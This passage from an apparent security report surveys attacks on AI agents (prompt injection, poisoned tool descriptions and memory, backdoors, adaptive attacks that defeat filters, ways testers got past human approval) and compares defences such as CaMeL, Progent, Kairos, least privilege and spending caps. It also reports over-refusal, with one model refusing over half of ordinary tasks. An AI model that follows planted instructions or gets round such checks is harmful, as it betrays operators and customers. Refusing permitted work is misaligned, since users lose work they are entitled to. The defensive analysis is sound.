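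Calling such easily removed safety training a flaw would stretch the word again, and it wouldn't lead to a repair, since the developer can no longer change a copy on somebody else's computer. The phrase "without owning it" in premise 2 was meant to exclude this person, but it does so only by leaving out a kind of misuse that developers care about a great deal.

The claim that both kinds of misuse depend on hostile input or a flaw in the system is safest when it is limited to people who have no right to set an agent's instructions or alter its parts, and when floods and poisoned models count as hostile input or flaws. It then covers nearly all the users and outsiders in the earlier cases, but not a dishonest manager or someone with their own copy of the model.

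### How published attacks get in

A survey of published attacks gives some idea of how many use each route. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 papers, advisories and incident reports and found 284 distinct attacks on agents. They counted attacks as distinct if the mechanism or the way in differed materially, so a new wording or a new victim did not add to the total. They sorted each attack into one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism. The last column below roughly matches their classes to the terms of the argument.

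| Class | Attacks | Share | Hostile input or flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools and the way agents call them | 70 | 24.7% | Often both |
| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 | 20.1% | Hostile input |
| Skills and other supplied components | 51 | 18.0% | A flaw the attacker made, sometimes in the form of text |
| Poisoned memory and document stores | 34 | 12.0% | Hostile input that waits |
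| Agents that write code or operate a computer | 24 | 8.5% | Either |
| Backdoors | 19 | 6.7% | A flaw the attacker made |
| Messages between agents | 18 | 6.3% | Hostile input from another agent |
| Goals and planning | 11 | 3.9% | Mostly hostile input |

Attacks on tools are the largest class and the hardest to assign to either hostile input or a flaw in the system. In a typical attack, someone puts misleading instructions in the description a model uses to learn what a tool does. The description is hostile input because the model reads and acts on it. But it is also part of a component the operator installed, so an engineer would call it a flaw in the system. Some tools behave well when the operator inspects them and change afterwards.

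Truong-Le and colleagues also grouped attacks by where the attacker inserts something and what event triggers it. The most common combination they list, with 33 attacks, is a tool description that takes effect when the agent chooses or runs the tool. Web pages, emails and other outside content that the agent acts on immediately account for 28 attacks, and skills that run as code account for 22. Only 14 attacks use a prompt typed to the agent.

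That last figure understates the danger from users, because the survey left out attacks that produce nothing worse than undesirable text. This excludes the abusive poem and most other jailbreaks. The numbers also describe what researchers have written about and, as Truong-Le and colleagues stress, don't measure how often criminals use each route.

The total number of attacks depends partly on judgement. Two people coded the sources separately and identified 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 were the same. They assigned the same class to 79 per cent of the attacks they could compare, and a third step settled the disagreements. The order of the three largest classes might well change if another team repeated the work.

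The survey also cannot prove that agents can be misused only through hostile input or flaws in the system. Truong-Le and colleagues looked for malicious attacks on agents, and included a source only if it gave enough detail to identify a concrete attack path, effect or safeguard. They were therefore unlikely to include a case such as a manager misusing her own password.

### Is the model's confusion a flaw that someone can repair?

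Instructions planted in an agent's input work only because the model may mistake data for instructions. If that weakness counts as a flaw, then hostile input of this kind is one way of exploiting a flaw, not a separate category. An operator's options depend on whether anyone can repair the weakness.

Vassilev and colleagues compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection. The comparison is encouraging. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls that such attacks peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely have the weakness, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Lilli shows that programmers can still overlook vulnerable code. But once the software keeps a field's name out of the command, no wording an attacker invents can enter the command there.

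David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because security staff who have spent years on websites may assume that prompt injection has an equivalent fix and build systems that rely on it. A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream and doesn't inherently distinguish between them. Developers can add that distinction by training the model to prefer instructions from the right source or by marking which passages are data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

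David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a *confused deputy*. This is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. The shop's agent becomes one when a stranger's email gets it to open the order database. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and says that operators should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a bad use for a language model.

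The two sources disagree less than their comparisons suggest, because Vassilev and colleagues describe the cause of the problem while David C warns about remedies. Like David C, Vassilev and colleagues say that current defences don't give full protection, and they suggest that designers assume injection will be possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly states that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* cited this as a reason to doubt the company's plans for agents. The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells agents and would gain from promising more.

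OpenAI continually tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a model to attack its browser agent, Atlas, by letting the model test each idea in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning. In one attack the model found, a planted email contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas to resist the attacks the model had found. This should make successful attacks rarer and more difficult, but the company concedes that guarantees are hard to give. For SQL injection, by contrast, parameterised queries also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

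OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison between prompt injection and scams. The most effective attacks now look less like commands and more like the stories a fraudster tells. Recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that read like a routine message about a company restructuring and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI's answer is to treat an agent like a customer service employee, whom somebody will eventually fool, and to limit the refunds that either can give.

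That is sensible advice for the shop, but the risk is less familiar than the comparison suggests. A fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next. Dziemian and colleagues found in their public competition that attacks often carried over from one model to another, and many businesses run agents on the same model, so an attack that works on one business's agent may work on many others. OpenAI is also more hopeful than David C about the long run, since it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. That would not necessarily settle their disagreement, because David C's point is that nothing in a model's design rules out its being fooled, even if it happens very rarely.

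Some researchers think operators don't have to wait for a better model to prevent prompt injection. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on preventing it through design. In a system designed this way, ordinary software limits which actions a stranger's text can influence, even if the model treats all of it as true. Vassilev and colleagues mention related ideas, such as using several models with different permissions.

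This is the best case for calling the weakness repairable, and it resembles the history of SQL injection more closely than David C's argument might suggest. Parameterised queries changed how programmers passed text to a database, without making the database able to recognise malicious users. But the repair is in the system around the model, and the model is as easy to confuse as before. David C recommends this approach himself while denying that anyone can fix the model, so the two views are compatible. His argument is also about current models, and doesn't rule out building one that handles instructions and data separately from the start.

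The evidence for existing defences is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but researchers had tested only 278 of these. The survey graded the protection as strong in 32 of the tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Because it counts pairings in the literature, weak defences that several papers used for comparison may lower the result. Even so, programmers have much stronger grounds for relying on parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection.

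The shop can reasonably assume that the model will always be prone to confusing instructions with data, and limit what the agent can do. If the refund software accepts only an order that the customer herself has opened, a planted email can't trigger a refund on another order, however persuasive it is. The same email could still mislead the agent into treating a lamp as safe in a bathroom. The agent has to get its information about lamps from somewhere, and a barrier between instructions and data can't separate true information from false.

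## Which defences work against which kind

One kind of defence makes the shop's model harder to fool, and developers do most of this work through training. The other limits what the agent can do once somebody fools it. That is mostly up to the shop, which chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The two approaches protect against different kinds of misuse, and either can make the agent less useful.

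### Training the model

Refusal training protects mainly against users such as the customer who wants an abusive poem. Training a model to rank the sources of its instructions protects mainly against outsiders such as the lamp seller. Both come with the model, so the shop has nothing to install.

Newer models resist planted instructions far better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo, the simulated workplace for testing agents, to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but 1.5 per cent of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero doesn't show immunity, because the attacks are fixed. A low rate can also mean a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. The attacks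 succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 27.8 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

This training also makes models refuse some lawful requests. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with prompt injection and became cautious, so there would probably be fewer refusals in a real shop. Those refusals could still include a customer's question about whether the dust from a broken fluorescent tube is poisonous.

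### Reminders and filters

Operators can add simple protections around the model. *Spotlighting* marks outside text as data, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after that text. An input filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks incoming text for injected instructions before it reaches the agent's model.

In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran these and three stronger defences on the same 629 AgentDojo attacks and 97 ordinary tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model.

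| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Input filter | Looks for injected instructions in tool results | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against permissions written for the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
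| CaMeL | Plans the task before reading any outside text | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions until a second model has reviewed them | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Kairos is the team's own system, and they ran each configuration only once. The two reminders had almost no effect on the attacks. The filter stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. A shop would soon switch off a filter that discarded that many legitimate emails.

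Filters on output can work much better if they look for something definite. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded used ordinary application code to check each response before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

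Such a check works only if someone can specify what it should look for. The shop could block any reply that contains another customer's address, but an attacker can disguise the data. Radware's ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT succeeded partly because the researchers did this. A list of strings can't define what makes a poem abusive, so a filter for offensive text has to be another model, which has a model's weaknesses.

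### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks. The new tests used attacks adapted to each defence.

| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
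| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Testing the input with a hidden task | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

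RPO and Circuit Breakers protect mainly against jailbreaks, and the other defences mainly against prompt injection. Both kinds performed poorly. MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants in a contest collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had a great deal of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop could not. The defences also faced different tests, so their rates can't be compared. But the results show that near-zero rates on fixed attacks are very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The same researchers still think filters are worth having because they block crude attempts and are easy to install.

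Later tests gave the attacker less information. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite attacks, telling it only whether each attempt had worked. They tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the rewritten ones got through. Five of the ten defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that model, but only Progent among them remained effective against the rewritten ones.

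*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. The adaptive rate is about twice the fixed rate, but it is still well below 90 per cent, probably because the attackers knew less and had fewer resources.

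None of the 12 defences used ordinary software to restrict the agent's actions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that researchers have mostly tested such designs against fixed attacks too. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, one such design. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack did no better, averaging 2.6 per cent over three runs. They used a single attack template and a small model, and describe the result as one data point.

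### Why a low rate is not safety

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The lamp seller can send 100 emails in an afternoon for free, and his chance of at least one success passes 50 per cent at the 69th. To keep his chance over 100 emails below 5 per cent, the shop would need a defence that fails only about once in 2,000 attempts.

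Measured success rates can rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after 100. The formula predicts 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates are lower probably because nearly every attempt fails on some tasks, while attacks on others succeed early. An attacker who can choose among tasks will look for those that are easier to attack.

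How much this matters depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If a hundredth email gets the shop's agent to recommend the wrong lamp, somebody can correct the reply, but if it gets the agent to send out the customer list, the leak can't be undone, even though the first 99 emails failed. A low success rate still helps against most of the text planted on web pages, because the people who plant it try one wording on everybody and rarely learn whether it worked.

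### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The login check on the shop's database and the limit built into its refund software are examples, and both work regardless of which instructions the model follows. If a planted email caused the model to request every address in the database, the database would still return only one.

Fixed permissions suit a shop whose agent repeats the same few tasks. An assistant with varied work needs different permissions for each task, which Progent provides. A language model writes a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces the list. In its designers' tests, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Hempel and colleagues got a smaller reduction, from 47.0 to 11.5 per cent, with little loss of useful work.

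This defence works only when someone can tell in advance what a task will need. On AgentDyn, a test of open-ended tasks, an agent defended by Progent completed 5.8 per cent of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5 per cent for an undefended agent.

Blunter restrictions can do more harm than the attacks they prevent. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which limiting the agent's tools cut the attack success rate from 4.3 per cent to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 86.6 per cent to 25.0 per cent.

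Permissions also fail through small coding mistakes. The defence that *The Same Zero* proposes checked where a message was going by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". It missed the fields in AgentDojo's email tool, which are called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". McKinsey's programmers made a comparable mistake with Lilli when they protected the contents of each field but not its name.

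### CaMeL at the shop

CaMeL, the 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which a privileged model plans the work and never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose a customer logs in, writes that her lamp is late, and asks the agent to find the courier's latest email and send her the new delivery date. The lamp seller, posing as the courier, has already sent the shop an email containing a hidden request for all the customers' addresses.

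1. The privileged model reads the customer's message, the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program: fetch the courier's latest email, extract a date from it, and send that date to the address on the customer's account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the seller's forged email and stores it where the privileged model can't see it. It also tags the email with its source and with who may read it.
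3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for a date. This model reads the hidden request and may well be fooled by it, but it has no tools, and the interpreter accepts nothing except a date. The date inherits the email's tags.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the shop's policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. The address came from the customer's account, so the message goes out.

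The theft fails because no line of the program looks up other customers, and the email cannot add such a line. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that only trusted information determines which tool calls are possible and in what order. Outside text can still affect which of the plan's existing branches runs.

The tags matter when the plan takes a recipient from an outsider's text. Suppose the customer asks the agent to send her phone number to the courier, at the address in the courier's latest email. Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in Willison's design, which has two models but no tags. The seller could get the quarantined model to return his own address, and a sound plan would then send him the number. In CaMeL the address carries the tag of the email it came from, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the customer to approve it.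 *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses mathematically the guarantee that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that the program's checks accept as trusted.

With CaMeL, the seller can still make the agent report a wrong delivery date. If the customer had asked for a summary of the email, the seller could have put almost anything in that summary. CaMeL also trusts whoever makes the request. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, keeps this assumption. It suits a personal assistant better than a shop's agent, because CaMeL will plan a refund for a customer who lies about a broken lamp.

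### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The designers also reported that no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded.

Other tests have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In the test by Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL completed 38.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7 per cent for the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. Both comparisons come from teams promoting rival systems. Hempel and colleagues also enforced CaMeL's policies with nobody available to approve blocked actions, and GPT-4.1 may write worse plans than o3. A shop should expect a drop somewhere in this range and measure it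 on its own tasks.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. Because CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any outside text, it copes badly with a request such as "follow the return steps in the courier's email", where the steps are in that text.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on what an attack would cost. Hempel and colleagues rank defences by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail:

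score = *U* × (1 − *ASR*)

CaMeL scores 37.9 on this measure, and the agent with no defence scores 43.8. The formula counts a successful attack as no worse than an unfinished task. That may be fair when the attack only causes a wrong answer about lamps, but it would be a mistake for a shop that could lose its whole customer list to one email to choose the undefended agent because of its higher score.

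### CaMeL's successors

Large operators often divide work between agents. One of the shop's agents might read the inbox, another write replies, and a third direct them both. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL isn't enough. The directing agent can paste text from an outsider's email into its instructions to the reply-writing agent, and the reply-writing agent then treats that text as a trusted request.

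Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and carries the tags across. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance work, separate copies lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drop was smaller for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

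Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, since they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare in advance for whatever might appear. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer an agent down a branch already in its plan. For example, if the plan included closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that looked like one could lead the agent to the attacker's site.

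CaMeLoT checks the agent's plan before any tool runs. For example, a shop could require staff approval before every large refund, and the software would search all the paths through the plan for one that issues a large refund without approval. If it found one, the planner could try again. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

Kairos has the same goal but doesn't restrict how the agent plans. It is meant to run an agent inside a sealed virtual machine and inspect every file change and network request that leaves. If the operator's policy neither permits nor forbids an action, Kairos holds that action while the agent keeps working on a private copy of the files. For example, an installation guide might get a coding agent to add a script, as many legitimate guides do. If the script then tries to send out a private key, a second model has enough evidence to discard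 it.

This defence gave by far the best balance of security and useful work in the AgentDojo comparison, though the test used simulated tools, not a real virtual machine. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8 per cent succeeded, against 52.4 per cent with no defence. Most of the successful attacks exploited requests that hand authority to a document, such as an instruction to do whatever an email says. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no particular action. The shop can reduce this risk by giving its agent narrow tasks.

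### Asking a person

An operator can have the agent stop for approval before it does anything serious. In principle this works against nearly every form of misuse, because a person can recognise an abusive poem as easily as a suspicious payment.

In practice, people stop reading approval requests. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and one in ten needs approval. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes more than five and a half hours, and nearly all will be harmless. CaMeL's designers list this fatigue among the limits of their system, and Willison notes that it can affect careful people. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

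Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. Sometimes they relied on approvers' fatigue. Sometimes the model determined when approval was needed, and they manipulated that decision. They also split harmful actions into steps too small to seem worth checking. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result, such as data theft, without anyone being asked to approve any step.

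Microsoft recommends that ordinary software decide when to ask for approval, and that the request describe the actual tool call instead of repeating the agent's account of it. A member of staff will probably agree to "Send reply to courier?" but is less likely to agree to "Send 400 customer addresses to an account created yesterday". Microsoft also suggests stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and an alarm for unusual numbers of requests. But an approval screen can't reveal a forged fact, as the data injection attacks on coding agents showed.

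### Caps on calls and spending

A cap ends a task after a certain number of model calls, tokens or pounds. It is the most direct protection against loops and against what Dehghantanha calls "Denial of Cash", an attack meant to run up the operator's bill. Decoy puzzles got past every filter that Kumar and colleagues tried, but a token limit still stops an agent working on one, because the limit applies whatever the agent is reading.

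A low cap also cuts off honest customers with complicated problems. A cap on the shop's total spending limits its losses, but lets an attacker stop the agent for everybody. Suppose the shop's normal bill is $900 a day and it caps the total at $1,000. If each hostile request costs $0.30, even with a limit of 20 calls, about 330 of them will use up the spare $100. A limit of $1 per customer would force the attacker to open about 100 accounts first.

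Limiting how much can be done in a given time also helps against theft and fraud. If a database opens no more than 20 records an hour, stealing a list of 50,000 customers takes more than 100 days. A daily limit on refunds caps how much someone can gain each day by repeating a lie that works.

### Ordinary patching

Some attacks, such as the break-in at Lilli, never involve the model's judgement, and for those the old remedies work best.

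Agent software needs a lot of this work. According to Microsoft, an audit of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch in January 2026. One let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that would let attackers run their own code.

Microsoft also advises operators to keep each outside tool at a set version and watch for changes. This conflicts with installing patches. A programmer who had stayed on an older version of Amazon Q would have avoided the release with the destructive prompt, but would also have missed any repairs in later releases. Someone therefore has to review each update before installing it, and a small company may not have the staff to do that.

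### Why stolen data is easier to stop than offensive text

Limits on permissions and data flow can stop a theft even when the attacker has completely fooled the model. For example, a rule that protects an address depends on where the address came from and where it is being sent, and ordinary software can check both.

Software that checks where data comes from and where it goes wouldn't stop the abusive poem. The shop's agent has to write text, and it would send a rude poem through the same tool and to the same page as a polite reply, using no private data. CaMeL wouldn't help either, because it treats the customer's own message as the trusted request. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from an agent's text, and attacks on availability, from what Kairos covers.

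Whether text is offensive depends on its meaning, so a model or a person has to judge it. The main protection is therefore refusal training, backed up by a filter or a human check. The shop could instead limit its agent to replies that staff wrote in advance. This would prevent the poems, but the agent would be unable to answer customers' unusual questions.

Refusal training makes a model less likely to obey an attacker, but it doesn't guarantee protection against theft. Halving the number of successful jailbreaks helps a shop that is worried about its reputation, but the shop would be unwise to let the agent open every customer's record because the new model is harder to fool.

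The lamp seller's false notice falls between the two. Permissions and separating designs can stop it from triggering a payment, but if the seller only wants the agent to repeat something untrue, the shop again has to rely on the model's judgement and on someone checking the answer.

| Defence | Users seeking forbidden output | Outsiders redirecting the agent | Data theft | Disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
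| Refusal training and instruction ranking | Main protection, but persistent users get through | Fewer successes, no guarantee | Fewer successes, no guarantee | Little help against decoys and loops |
| Filters | Catch some requests and answers | Catch crude attempts, and some honest text | Good for known secrets, weaker if the thief disguises them | Miss most wasted work |
| Least privilege | Limits actions, not words | Limits actions, not false answers | Strong: limits what a fooled model can reach | Can prevent deletion, not loops |
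| Separating designs such as CaMeL | None, because they trust the user | Stop new actions, not false information | Strong where policies cover the data | Limited: outside text can't add steps, but can slow existing ones |
| Human confirmation | Good if somebody reads the text | Catches odd actions, misses forged facts | Good if the screen shows the real data and recipient | Can prevent deletion, not wasted work |
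| Caps | Slow down repeated attempts | Limit losses such as refunds | Limit how much leaves | Main protection: limit the cost of each attack |
| Patching | Little | Closes routes such as rewriting the system prompt | Strong against break-ins that bypass the model | Strong against deletion or crashes through software flaws |
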